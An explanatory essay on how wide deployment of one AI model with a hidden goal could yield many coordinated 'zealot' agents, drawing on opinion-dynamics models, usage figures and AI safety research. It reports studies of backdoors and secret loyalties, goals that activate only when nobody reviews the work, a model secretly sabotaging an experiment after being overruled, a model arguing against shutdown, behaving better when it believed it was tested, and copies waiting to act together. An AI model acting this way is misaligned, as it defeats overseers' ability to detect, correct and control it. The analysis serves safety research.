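# How wide use of one AI model could make misaligned zealots numerous

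## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Opinion dynamics is the study of how views spread through a group whose members influence one another. Researchers in the field call a member who influences others but never changes position a "zealot", and they have found that a few zealots can sway or unsettle a much larger group. An operator can run thousands of copies of one AI model, so a flaw in a popular model's aims could produce many zealots at once.

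If 1,000 AI agents each have an independent 5% chance of being misaligned, meaning that they tend to act against what people intend, about 50 will be misaligned. The number will fall between about 36 and 64 in 95% of cases. Now suppose that 400 of the agents run on one model, and that this model picked up a goal in training that nobody intended. Then all 400 are misaligned. They also pursue the same goal, whereas 50 agents with separate faults would have no reason to. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same distinction for banks, treating one faulty agent as a model-risk problem and a fleet on one shared model as a threat to financial stability.

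### Models, weights and copies

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to do tasks such as answering questions, summarising and translating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model works and learns. The program passes its input through layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, over billions or trillions of examples. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour by hand, so they can end up with a model whose aims they do not fully know.

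One way this happens is goal misgeneralisation, in which the model learns a goal that fits the training data but is wrong for new cases. For example, a purchasing model's training records might always show supplier A as the cheapest. "Buy cheaply" and "buy from A" fit those records equally well. If the model learns the second goal, its purchases will look right until A raises its prices.

The model's output depends on its weights and its context, which is the prompt plus whatever has built up in the conversation. An AI agent is a model with added software that lets it plan, use tools and pursue a task with little supervision.

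A model's weights are data, so an operator can load the same file onto as many machines as it can pay for. Copies can also share a machine. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what would count as an individual in a language-model system, notes that a single graphics chip can process several conversations in parallel. But training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which favours a few models with many copies each. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) therefore expects many agents to run on a small number of similar models if current trends continue, though it grants that newcomers have recently built strong models more cheaply.

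*Where is the Mind?* uses "model" to mean the function defined by an architecture and weights. That function stays the same while a running instance changes during a conversation. Arguing with one copy therefore changes that copy's context but not the weights or any other copy.

### How agents influence one another

Agents influence one another mostly through text. One agent reads another's message or report as part of its input, and its next answer shifts. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) describes an experiment that exposed neutral agents to a minority of persistently biased ones. The neutral agents' opinions moved toward the minority's. With Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, they moved faster and further than a standard numerical model of opinion change predicted. The neutral agents adopted the minority's rhetoric more than its position, so the group looked more united than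 it was.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment that comes closer to the present worry. Ju and colleagues altered one agent's parameters so that it treated false information as true. The falsehood spread to other agents through ordinary conversation in a group chat, and it persisted because they drew on shared stores of knowledge.

### The terms

The examples below use an invented population of 1,000 purchasing agents that compare notes on suppliers. Of these, 400 run on a model M.

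| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zealot (committed agent) | An agent that influences others but never changes its own position | An agent that recommends supplier A whatever the others report |
| Persuadable agent | An agent whose position can change in response to others | An agent that switches to A after reading several recommendations |
| Hidden goal | An aim a model acquired in training that its developers did not intend or do not know about | "Buy from A", where the developers wanted "buy cheaply" |
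| Copy | One running instance of a model, with the same weights as the others but its own prompt and context | The instance of M that buys paper for one school |
| Model monoculture | A population of AI agents in which most run on one model or on close relatives of it | 400 agents on M and 300 on adapted versions of M |
| Deployment share (*s*) | The fraction of agents in a stated population that run on a given model | 400 of 1,000, so *s* = 0.4 |
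| Expression rate (*e*) | The fraction of a misaligned model's relevant decisions in which it acts on the hidden goal | M favours A in three supplier choices out of four, so *e* = 0.75 |
| Zealot fraction (*z*) | The fraction of the whole population that acts as zealots for one position | All 400 copies push A and never relent, so *z* = 0.4 |
| Tipping threshold (*τ*) | The smallest zealot fraction that moves the persuadable agents to the zealots' position | 100 zealots carry the rest and 99 do not, so *τ* = 0.1 |
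| Concentration index | The sum of the squared deployment shares: 1 when one model has everything, 1/*m* for *m* equal models | Shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34 |

A deployment share is only meaningful for a stated population. M may run 40% of the purchasing agents in one industry but only 2% of all agents. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the similar point that whether AI models agree too much depends on which models and questions one includes, and on what one thinks independence would look like. The argument also doesn't strictly need a monoculture. If the threshold is 0.1, a share of 0.4 is more than enough, even though it is less than half.

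Whether a population tips depends partly on chance, so experimenters need a working rule for *τ*. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) runs 200 simulations for each committed fraction and sets *τ* to the smallest fraction at which the population flips in half of them.

The word "zealot" had a looser meaning before it came to mean someone who never changes their opinion. According to *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), the zealots in Mauro Mobilia's 2003 voter model favoured one opinion and could return to it at a given rate, whatever the others thought. The older meaning may suit language models better, because other agents might talk a copy out of its position within one conversation, but the next conversation would start again from the same weights.

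### The premises

No single paper seems to set out the whole argument. Its AI half is familiar from work on takeover by AI systems. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* imagines a company that trains a single model, "Alex", and then deploys many copies of it to automate research. Paul Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* takes up why failures might come at once across many systems. The other half, about what zealots do to the agents around them, comes from opinion dynamics, and joining the two is an inference. Step by step it runs:

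1. Copies of a model share its weights. This is true by definition; what needs checking is how many agents are copies. Measuring the deployment share does that.
2. A hidden goal sits in the weights. Training works by adjusting weights, so an aim that training instils should be there and not in any one user's prompt. Checking the copies for a common goal tests this.
3. Each copy therefore holds the goal. This is an inference from the two lines above, and the same check across different prompts and tasks tests it.
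4. Each copy keeps the goal under social pressure. The definition of a zealot demands this and sharing weights does not guarantee it. The test is to have other agents argue with the copies.
5. So the zealot fraction equals the deployment share, *z* = *s*. This is bookkeeping, and it stands or falls with the measured share and the checks on the copies.
6. A large enough zealot fraction tips the rest. Mathematical models of opinion give estimates of the threshold, and experiments with populations of language-model agents test them.

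The equality *z* = *s* holds only if the model is misaligned; otherwise its copies add no zealots, however widely it is used. A separate calculation is needed for the probability that the model is misaligned and for how the risk changes when agents run on several models.

Even for a misaligned model, the equality assumes that every copy always acts on the goal. A better first estimate is *z* = *s* × *e*, which gives 0.3 for the purchasing agents. It is a simplification to count an agent that pushes A three-quarters of the time as three-quarters of a zealot, but modellers already work with fractional zealots.

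*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, directly criticizes the step from shared weights to a shared goal. It argues that the thing with a coherent set of goals may include shared memory, context or a swarm of subagents as well as weights. Even a goal that sits in the weights might be indexical, meaning it refers to whoever holds it. If every copy has the goal "keep me running", each copy has a different thing to protect, whereas "send orders to A" gives them all the same aim. The argument for numerous zealots needs hidden goals about the world rather than about the copy, so it is weaker for a model whose unintended aims mostly concern itself.

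It is also not safe to assume that copies of a model would hold firm under pressure. Bengio and colleagues define sycophancy as the tendency of AI models to flatter or validate their users, even when this makes the models less accurate. A model that gives in to users may also give in to other agents, and a copy that gives in permanently is not a zealot.

Tipping also has exceptions. *Zealots Help Sway Popular Opinions* (Than, 2015) reports simulations in which nearly everyone adopted an opinion that had enough zealots, but only when rival opinions lacked enough zealots of their own. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) shows that some forms of social influence can override zealotry altogether. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), stubborn agents making up as much as a tenth of a language-model population broke up agreement but did not win over the other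 agents.

### Why opinion models usually have few zealots

The simplest setting for zealots is the voter model. At each step, a randomly chosen agent adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. If that agent is a zealot, it keeps its own opinion. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, made "a small fraction of the population" zealots, and *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012) describes earlier work on zealots in much the same words.

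The models probably include few zealots partly for realism, since they describe human populations, and people who never change their minds are presumably rare on most questions. Small numbers also make the results more interesting, because it would be much less surprising if 400 zealots in 1,000 mattered. Mobilia and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of zealots on two sides, the typical swing in overall opinion shrinks as one over the square root of the number of zealots, regardless of the size of the population. A handful can therefore deny either side a secure majority among a thousand voters or a million.

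The mathematics doesn't require zealots to be scarce. The 2007 paper has curves for 1,000 voters with as many as 512 zealots, and Kitching and colleagues rule out only the case in which everyone is a zealot, since no opinion could then change. Setting *z* = 0.4 in such a model is therefore legitimate, but there was no reason to do it before. Stubborn people form their convictions one by one, whereas 400 copies of an AI model can arrive together when a large customer switches models.

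The zealots would also all favor the same opinion, which Starnini and colleagues call one-sided zealotry. In mixed zealotry, groups of zealots hold different opinions. One-sided zealotry is more dangerous because it pushes people toward a single opinion, while mixed zealots tend to preserve several. Two popular models with opposed hidden goals would be a mixed case.

### Correlated mistakes and correlated goals

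Much of the research on AI monoculture concerns mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because its failures are correlated. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a Gradient Institute report, calls this problem "monoculture collapse" when it occurs among AI agents, and rates the risk highest when all the agents run on the same base model.

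*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents did no better than a single agent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that this kind of failure looks like successful corroboration to an overseer, because every agent gives the same confident answer.

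A correlated mistake repeats the same wrong answer, while a correlated goal can produce behaviour that differs from case to case. If 400 purchasing agents misread a date format, they make the same error 400 times, and correcting one invoice reveals the others. If 400 agents aim to send orders to supplier A, one may write a favourable review, another may leave a cheaper bid out of a summary, and a third may bring up delivery times when someone objects to the price. Counting matching answers would catch the date error but could entirely miss the favouritism towards supplier A.

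In the voter model, an agent that never changes its position is a zealot, whether a goal or a mistake keeps it there. A shared mistake that no argument could shift would therefore have the same effect as a shared goal. Outside the model, however, evidence can usually correct a mistake, while an agent with a goal has a reason to find a way round the evidence.

The 2025 Gradient Institute report also distinguishes monoculture, which comes from how the system was built, from conformity, which comes from agents influencing each other as they interact. The zealot argument depends on both, because monoculture produces the committed agents and conformity sways everyone else. Studies of correlated error bear mainly on monoculture, and only indirectly, because two models from different developers can miss the same benchmark questions and still have no goals in common.

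## Measuring how much of a population runs on one model

The argument requires a value for the deployment share, *s*, but most published figures measure something else, such as a company's revenue or how many businesses have tried its models. Estimating *s* from those figures means choosing a population, what to count in it, and which models are similar enough to count as one.

### Which population

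Zealots matter because of the agents they influence, so the natural population to measure is a group of agents that read one another's output. Ownership is a poor guide to who belongs in that group, because two departments of one company may run agents that never communicate, and agents from fifty companies may bargain with one another on the same marketplace.

Suppose a school district sets up a small purchasing team on model M. M's share then depends on where one draws the line (the numbers are invented):

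| Population | Agents | On M | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The district's purchasing team | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| All the district's agents | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| The 1,000 purchasing agents that compare notes on suppliers | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| All agents on an online marketplace | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

All four shares are correct. For someone worried that the team will sign a bad contract, the relevant share is 100%, which leaves nobody to persuade, so M's goals determine what the team does. For someone worried about supplier ratings across the marketplace, the relevant share is 20%.

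A market-wide share also doesn't show how the copies are spread. A share of 20% might mean that every company runs a fifth of its agents on M, or that a fifth of the companies run all of their agents on M and the rest run none. Suppose agents talk only to others in their own company, and the tipping threshold is 0.25. In the first case, M's share is below the threshold in every company, so it tips no one. In the second, every agent in a fifth of the companies already runs on M, and M has no influence on the rest.

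Large companies seem to use several models. In *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, 81% of them were testing or running models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year before. But companies may use different models for different jobs more than they mix models within one job. Google's Gemini models did well across most uses in the survey but much less well in coding, which suggests that customers pick a model for each task. A company with three model families could easily have three teams, each using only one family.

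### What to count

The simplest opinion models count agents, because each agent holds one opinion and all agents have equal influence. Real agents differ in how much they do and how many others read what they write. Suppose M's 400 purchasing agents make 30 decisions a day each and the other 600 make 20. M then makes 12,000 of 24,000 decisions, or 50%. Suppose every agent also writes one report a day, and two agents read each report from M while eight read each of the others. M's reports then account for 800 of 5,600 readings, or about 14%.

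So M has 40% of the agents, 50% of the decisions and 14% of the readership. The zealot argument is mostly about whom M persuades, which makes readership the better unit for it. Decisions are better if the worry is what M buys. Counting agents is a reasonable compromise when nobody has recorded who reads what.

It isn't always obvious what counts as one agent. A service may start a fresh copy for each request, and a single agent may plan with one model and write with another. When measuring persuasion, it makes sense to attribute each message to the model that wrote it.

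### Usage in 2026

There seems to be no public count of how many AI agents run on each model. The available figures come mostly from investors and companies that sell access to models, and they measure tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), requests, money or users.

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a vendor that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one service. In the week beginning October 19, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 26.5% of the text requests there, compared with 18.5% for OpenAI and 5.5% for Anthropic. By revenue, the order of these three companies is reversed. *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot*, by the market research firm Counterpoint Research, puts Anthropic at 31.4% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI at 29.0% and DeepSeek at 0.2%.

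The periods and customers differ, but those differences can hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. DeepSeek's models are cheap, and because anyone can download them, other firms can run them without paying DeepSeek. Ranking companies by users would give yet another order. Counterpoint Research puts the total at 3.8 billion users, with Meta, Google and OpenAI in the lead, though Meta took only 1.4% of revenue. Revenue is probably the worst of these measures for the zealot argument, because a cheap model can send just as many messages as an expensive one.

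Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* shows the same split between token use and spending within one vendor's traffic. In April 2026, Google led by tokens and Anthropic by spending. Personal assistants used 40% of the tokens but accounted for about 20% of the cost, while coding agents accounted for about 20% of both. The shares also changed quickly, with Google's share of spending rising from 8% in March to 21% in April.

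Survey results for large companies depend heavily on who runs the survey and what they ask. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports a16z's survey of 100 chief information officers, in which OpenAI had 56% of spending on models and 44% of the companies used Anthropic's models. A company that uses three developers' models counts once for each, so the 44% isn't a share of total use. Another venture capital firm, Menlo Ventures, had put Anthropic first in mid-2025 and OpenAI second with 25% of enterprise usage. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, as Dataconomy notes.

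OpenRouter's data records what developers ran rather than what executives remember. But because OpenRouter is a service for switching between models, its customers probably use a wider variety of them than a company with a single contract does. The data also leaves out requests that users keep private. Its figures count input and output text together, so a model that reads long documents and writes one-line answers looks more influential than it is.

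Usage figures also go out of date quickly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) studied about 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. By late October, one version of one DeepSeek model was processing 123 trillion tokens in thirty days.

### A company's share and a model's share

Nearly all of these figures are for whole companies, and a company serves several models at once. OpenRouter breaks down requests with a context of about 10,000 tokens by exact model version. Four versions of DeepSeek's Flash model, released between April and October 2026, each handled about 200 million of these requests in a week. Together they handled roughly a fifth of such requests, but the most popular handled only about 5%. If a hidden goal entered just one of the four, 5% is the better estimate of the share of requests affected.

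Jev 1.13, from a developer called Typesafe, had the most requests of any model in that band. It isn't in OpenRouter's top ten by tokens, presumably because its requests are short.

Companies also differ in how their customers are divided among model versions. a16z found that 75% of Anthropic's customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its newest models, in production, while many of OpenAI's customers were still using earlier models. So if the two companies had equal market shares, a single Anthropic model could still have a larger share than any single OpenAI model. But the 75% figure combines two models, and it counts customers rather than how much they use each model.

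A model's share can't be larger than the share of the developer that serves it, as long as both are measured for the same population and in the same unit. This limit doesn't cover adapted versions that other companies release under their own names.

### Will AI systems become more alike?

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, gave reasons to expect advanced AI systems to be homogeneous, chiefly in the sense that they would be about equally aligned or misaligned. He argued that training a system will cost far more than running it, so whoever can afford to train one can afford to run many copies, and will adapt them to new jobs rather than train another. He expected most other organisations to buy or license the system because that will be cheaper than training a rival. Competitors, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI, will imitate the method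 that worked because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use the first system to help build its successors, or build them on top of it, so its alignment or misalignment will tend to carry over.

Hubinger expected bolder newcomers to appear once costs fell, but thought their systems would by then be too far behind the leaders' to pose an existential threat.

The points about cost are directly relevant to deployment share, but imitation and inheritance could give two models similar goals even when neither has a large share.

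If Hubinger is right, aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist side by side, so much depends on getting the first advanced system right. Similar systems should also cooperate easily. He thought this made disastrous conflicts between AIs less likely, but it would also leave people with fewer warning signs. A lone deceptive AI might act too early in case its developers replace it with one that has different goals. Copies that share a goal, and expect their successors to share it too, can wait until they can all act at once. Unlike most zealots, they would not push anyone towards their position before then.

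Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that people should always specify in what way systems are homogeneous. He expected systems to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data, which developers use to train an existing model further for a particular job. He thought alignment depends significantly on fine-tuning, so shared algorithms don't imply shared alignment. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, which people were already fine-tuning for many different tasks. Shah still expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, because people would work to make them so.

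Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only until a model is general enough to do everything its owner needs. After that, fine-tuning mostly tells the model which task to do, and he didn't expect that to change what the model is ultimately after. Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3. Hubinger thought it was probably true only of models that coherently pursue an objective of their own, and said he was quite uncertain. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a model is. Fine-tuned versions should count as copies if the model has a stable aim that it brings to every task, but if it is closer to a bundle of habits, fine-tuning could replace the habits that matter.

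Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about warning signs. Shah listed several ways one could arise. For example, a deceptive system might be too clumsy to hide its deception, or a researcher might demonstrate it. Homogeneity clearly rules out only the case in which a different AI exposes the deception. Some of the dispute was about what counts as a warning sign, since Shah included problems that developers catch during training, while Hubinger meant real harm from a deployed system.

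Another commenter compared AI systems to fighter planes, which in any given war tend to look much alike whichever side builds them. Someone replied that this depends on the reference class, since vehicles as a whole vary widely even though fighter planes are very similar. One model's share of deployment likewise depends on which AI systems are counted.

The 2026 figures are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which nearly everyone buys the same model. DeepSeek was the most-used developer on OpenRouter, with little more than a quarter of the requests, spread across several versions. The figures don't settle the whole argument, which was about the alignment of more advanced systems rather than their popularity.

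### Which models count as the same

Copies with identical weights count as one model, even if their prompts differ. However, OpenRouter ranks the free and paid variants of a model separately, so calculating a model's share from its tables requires adding the variants together.

When versions have different weights, which ones to count depends mostly on when the hidden goal arose in training. Developers usually train a base model first and then adapt it. If the goal arose in the base model, every model built on that base is a candidate for the count, including versions adapted by other companies. If it arose in the last round of fine-tuning for one product, the count includes only that product and anything built on it.

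Distilled models are harder to classify. A developer trains a distilled model on another model's outputs, so the two may share no weights. The distilled model may also inherit the original's flaws, but until someone has tested for this, it should be counted only in a high estimate of how much of the population runs on the original.

Usually nobody knows when the goal entered, or whether one exists, so it is better to give a low and a high share than to average them. Of the 1,000 purchasing agents, 400 run on M and 300 on adapted versions of M. Suppose there is an even chance that M's goal survived in all the adapted versions or in none. The true share is then either 0.4 or 0.7, and the average is 0.55. If the threshold is 0.5, someone using the average would predict that the population will tip, although the chance is one in two.

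Some models have no known family. Space Bunny Alpha, the third most-used model on OpenRouter over thirty days, processed 46.9 trillion tokens, but OpenRouter lists its author only as "stealth". It could be closely related to another model in the top ten.

### A worked example

On one day in late October 2026, the ten most-used models on OpenRouter processed 16.86 trillion tokens in all (5.42, 2.27, 2.21, 1.52, 1.40, 1.04, 0.89, 0.80, 0.68 and 0.63 trillion). Here, those tokens count as the whole population. Three of the ten are versions of DeepSeek's Flash model: an October release of V4.1 (5.42), a September release of V4.1 (2.21) and a July release of V4 (0.63).

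The low count treats every entry as a separate model. The October release then has a share of 5.42 / 16.86, or 32%. Squaring all ten shares and adding them gives a concentration index of 0.17.

The middle count merges releases of the same numbered model, assuming that a goal in one is probably in the other. The two V4.1 releases have a combined share of 45%. Merging two models with shares *x* and *y* raises the index by 2*xy*, because (*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + *y*² + 2*xy*. Here that adds 2 × 0.32 × 0.13, or about 0.08, which brings the index to 0.25.

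The high count combines all models from the same developer. DeepSeek's three entries then total 49%. Combining them, along with two GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, raises the index to 0.30.

| Count | What counts as one model | Largest share | Concentration index | Number of equal models with the same index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Each listed version | 32% | 0.17 | 6.0 |
| Middle | All releases of one numbered model | 45% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
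| High | All models from one developer | 49% | 0.30 | 3.4 |

With a tipping threshold of 0.4, the largest group is too small to tip the rest under the low count but big enough under the middle count. The answer therefore depends on whether the September and October releases count as the same model. The distinction also matters over time. Over the previous thirty days, the September release had processed almost three times as many tokens as the October release, but by the end of that period the October release was well ahead. A goal introduced by the update would have gone from no share to the largest share on the list within days.

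These shares are too high for OpenRouter as a whole because they leave out every model below tenth place. If the top ten handled only half of the platform's tokens, the three shares would fall to about 16%, 23% and 24%. Halving a share quarters its square, so the low index would fall further, to between 0.04 and 0.05.

The index is the chance that two tokens picked at random came from the same model. It summarizes how varied a population is well, but it is less good at showing whether one model could tip the rest. A population split evenly among four models has an index of 0.25, and so does one where a single model runs half the agents and hundreds of others each run a tiny share. If tipping a population takes 40% of its agents, only the model with half the agents could do it by itself.

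## Checking that every copy holds the same goal and keeps it

If 40% of a population's agents are copies of one model, they are all zealots only if each copy acts on the hidden goal and keeps doing so when other agents disagree. These conditions are separate, because a copy might rarely push supplier A but never back down, or push A at every chance but drop the subject as soon as someone objects.

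### Why identical weights behave differently

Copies behave differently mainly because they read different text. The company that deploys a copy usually writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the copy reads before anything a user types. If those instructions tell a copy to buy only from local firms, and A is abroad, the copy has little opportunity to favour A. A copy's role matters too, since one that only checks invoices never chooses a supplier. Some copies also read notes from earlier sessions. A goal may also depend on a trigger, a feature of the input that switches the behaviour on.

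Copies of a model can also act differently by chance, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed each model in a fictional AI laboratory where the project lead had overruled its objections to an experiment. In 20 runs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model secretly interfered with the experiment 11 times, interfered and told the team eight times, and followed its instructions once. Another AI model improvised the rest of the scene, so the conversations also diverged for that reason.

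The expression rate here is 55% counting only secret interference and 95% counting all interference. The higher figure is probably more relevant to zealots, because they can sway other agents openly. Twenty runs is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval around 55% is about 34% to 74%. Nobody had trained Gemini to have this aim, so the experiment provides evidence about how much copies vary but little evidence about hidden goals.

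The situation can affect a model's behavior even more than chance does. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models on 35 scenarios that tempt AI agents to act against the people they work for. The models scored near zero when the threat and the opportunity were absent. Any report of an expression rate should therefore state the setting in which it was measured.

### From share to zealot fraction

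The zealot fraction *z* is roughly *s* × *e*, so a low expression rate can make it much smaller than *s*. If M runs 40% of the agents and acts on its goal in 20% of relevant decisions, then *z* = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. That is equivalent to 80 zealots among the 1,000 purchasing agents, compared with 400 if M always acted on its goal. With a tipping threshold of 0.1, 400 zealots would tip the rest but 80 would not. M would need an expression rate of at least 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%, to reach the threshold.

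The product is an average, and a rate of 20% can come about in very different ways:

| Why *e* is 20% | Copies acting on the goal | Zealot fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy acts on one decision in five, at random | About 80 of 400, different ones each time | About 8% |
| 80 copies have prompts that set the goal off | The same 80 throughout | 8% overall, far more in a team made up of those copies |
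| Something sets off every copy one day in five | None on four days, all 400 on the fifth | 0%, then 40% |

The goal is probably least dangerous if each copy expresses it at random. A copy that recommends A in one decision out of five recommends someone else in the other four, so its neighbours mostly hear the honest answer from it. Eighty copies that constantly push A are much more like the zealots in the models.

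When something sets off all the copies together, the 8% average is wrong for any given day. A budget deadline shared by every school could trigger them all at once. One day might be too short to win over the other agents, and the copies would be recommending other suppliers again the next morning. But a lasting change of opinion may not be needed if the decision that matters happens that day.

### Measured expression rates

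Researchers can measure *e* in models deliberately trained to have a hidden objective. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician, but only with users whose extreme views would help that politician. The loyalty showed in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of new conversations that met this condition, from the smallest model to the largest. It showed in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet it, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

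The true rates may be a little lower than 70%. An AI judge classified the conversations, and the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with five, all of them false alarms. The rate depends on the training. Three more models, whose training data contained about 3% to 12.5% loyalty examples, had rates of 55.5% to 64.5%.

Other implanted behaviours are less dependable. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many responses, while others, such as loyalty to a particular country, may appear only in specific contexts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) retested 13 smaller models from the collection, using prompts meant to bring out each behaviour. Only seven showed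 their behaviour more than half the time and clearly more often than the original model did.

The model that was supposed to favour Russian interests in policy analysis failed the retest. It may rarely show this slant, or the slant may be too slight for the grader to notice. A slight slant could still influence other agents that read enough of the model's reports, so a low score here is only weak reassurance.

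All these tests supply the condition that triggers the goal, but that condition might be rare in ordinary use. Suppose one in ten of M's supplier decisions triggers its goal, and M then acts on the goal 70% of the time. Its overall expression rate is 7%, and with *s* = 0.4 the zealot fraction is 2.8%. If every decision triggered the goal, the fraction would be 28%. So how often the condition arises can matter more than how reliably the model responds to it.

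A test can also change the rate it is meant to measure. In the experiments from Anthropic's *agentic misalignment*, a version of the company's model Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. Rates from obviously artificial tests could therefore be too low.

### Goals that appear only under some conditions

A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves a particular person or organisation, called its principal. Secret loyalties vary in how easily they are triggered and how freely the model chooses its actions. The narrowest kind is close to a backdoor, in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. A model with the broadest kind would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and take whatever action seemed best. Lamerton and Roger built a loyalty between these two extremes. For comparison, they also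 trained a simple backdoor, which worked almost 100% of the time.

With a fixed trigger, *e* is roughly how often the trigger appears. Anyone who knew the phrase and could get it in front of every copy could switch them all on together. With a broad loyalty, *e* depends on whether the model judges that acting is worth it, so two copies with the same loyalty but different information might decide differently. It is still unclear whether anyone can train a broad loyalty on purpose.

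The condition can be ordinary. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One left out safety warnings, for example, and another argued against its own shutdown. Suppose M has a condition like this and people review the work of 100 of its 400 purchasing copies. The reviewers would find no misbehavior in those 100, while the other 300 could all be pushing supplier A. If they were, the zealot fraction would be 0.3, but the reviewers would estimate it at zero.

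Ordinary models also have conditional behaviours that nobody put there on purpose. Kane and colleagues discuss a version of Google's Gemma that expresses apparent distress, but only after several turns of conversation, and a version of Qwen that falsely claims to have run code. Their own test prompts didn't elicit Qwen's false claims, and it took another team's large automated search to find prompts that did.

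Since copies share weights, a test of the weights covers all of them, whereas a test conversation covers one context. Kane and colleagues propose testing the weights by fine-tuning a small, random part of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour tends to pick it up more easily. When they let 5% of the trainable weights change, Qwen reached 64% of the level that full fine-tuning produced for false claims about running code. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the automated search had not found in it either. An auditor has to guess the behaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger. The method doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in use, so it can't supply a value for *e*.

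### One outcome for all, or one for each copy

Copies that all act on a hidden goal can still work against each other if the goal is about the copy itself, such as "keep me running", or about the copy's own user. If M had learned to get its own customer the best deal by any means, 400 copies working for 400 schools might all be stubborn, but they would compete for the same cheap stock rather than act as zealots for one position.

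One way to check is to give a copy a choice in which the two kinds of goal would lead to different actions. For instance, a copy might learn that supplier A will get more business if the copy hands its order over to another copy. It should hand the order over if its goal is for A to get the business, and refuse if its goal is to make the purchase itself.

A loyalty to a named principal ought to give every copy the same goal, and Lamerton and Roger's main models almost always limited their loyalty to the intended politician. However, the researchers had trained them on counterexamples in which the model refused to help other politicians. A version without counterexamples showed the loyalty in 19% of conversations about someone else, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one. A loyalty that arose by accident would probably not come with such counterexamples, so it might be to a type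 of person rather than one individual. Copies that met different people of that type would then support different principals. Even copies with the same principal may disagree about what that principal wants if they have different evidence.

The distinction also affects how soon people discover the misalignment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* notes that a model whose goal concerns only its current task or instance might run a greater risk of getting caught, because it doesn't have the option to wait. Copies with a shared goal do have that option, as Hubinger argued, so the kind of goal that matters most for the zealot argument may also produce the fewest early incidents.

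Agents can also act together even if training didn't give them a common goal. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on a shared channel during a July 2026 incident at OpenAI joined an unauthorised project. This doesn't prove that the agents had a hidden goal.

### Whether copies hold out against other agents

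A high expression rate doesn't guarantee that a copy will keep its goal under peer pressure. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) tested how readily models change their answers to yes-or-no questions. Each model was told how it had supposedly answered and how many of its ten peers had given the opposite answer, and then it answered again. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash usually switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini switched when 40% to 50% disagreed, so a minority could be enough.

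In both models, small amounts of disagreement had little effect, but past a certain point the chance of switching rose steeply. That point depended on the question as well as the model. When Gemini had supposedly said yes to a question about its values, it took about 85% disagreement to change the answer, but only 63% when it had supposedly said no. The pattern was reversed for questions about attitudes, where it took 63% to change a yes to a no and 93% to change a no to a yes.

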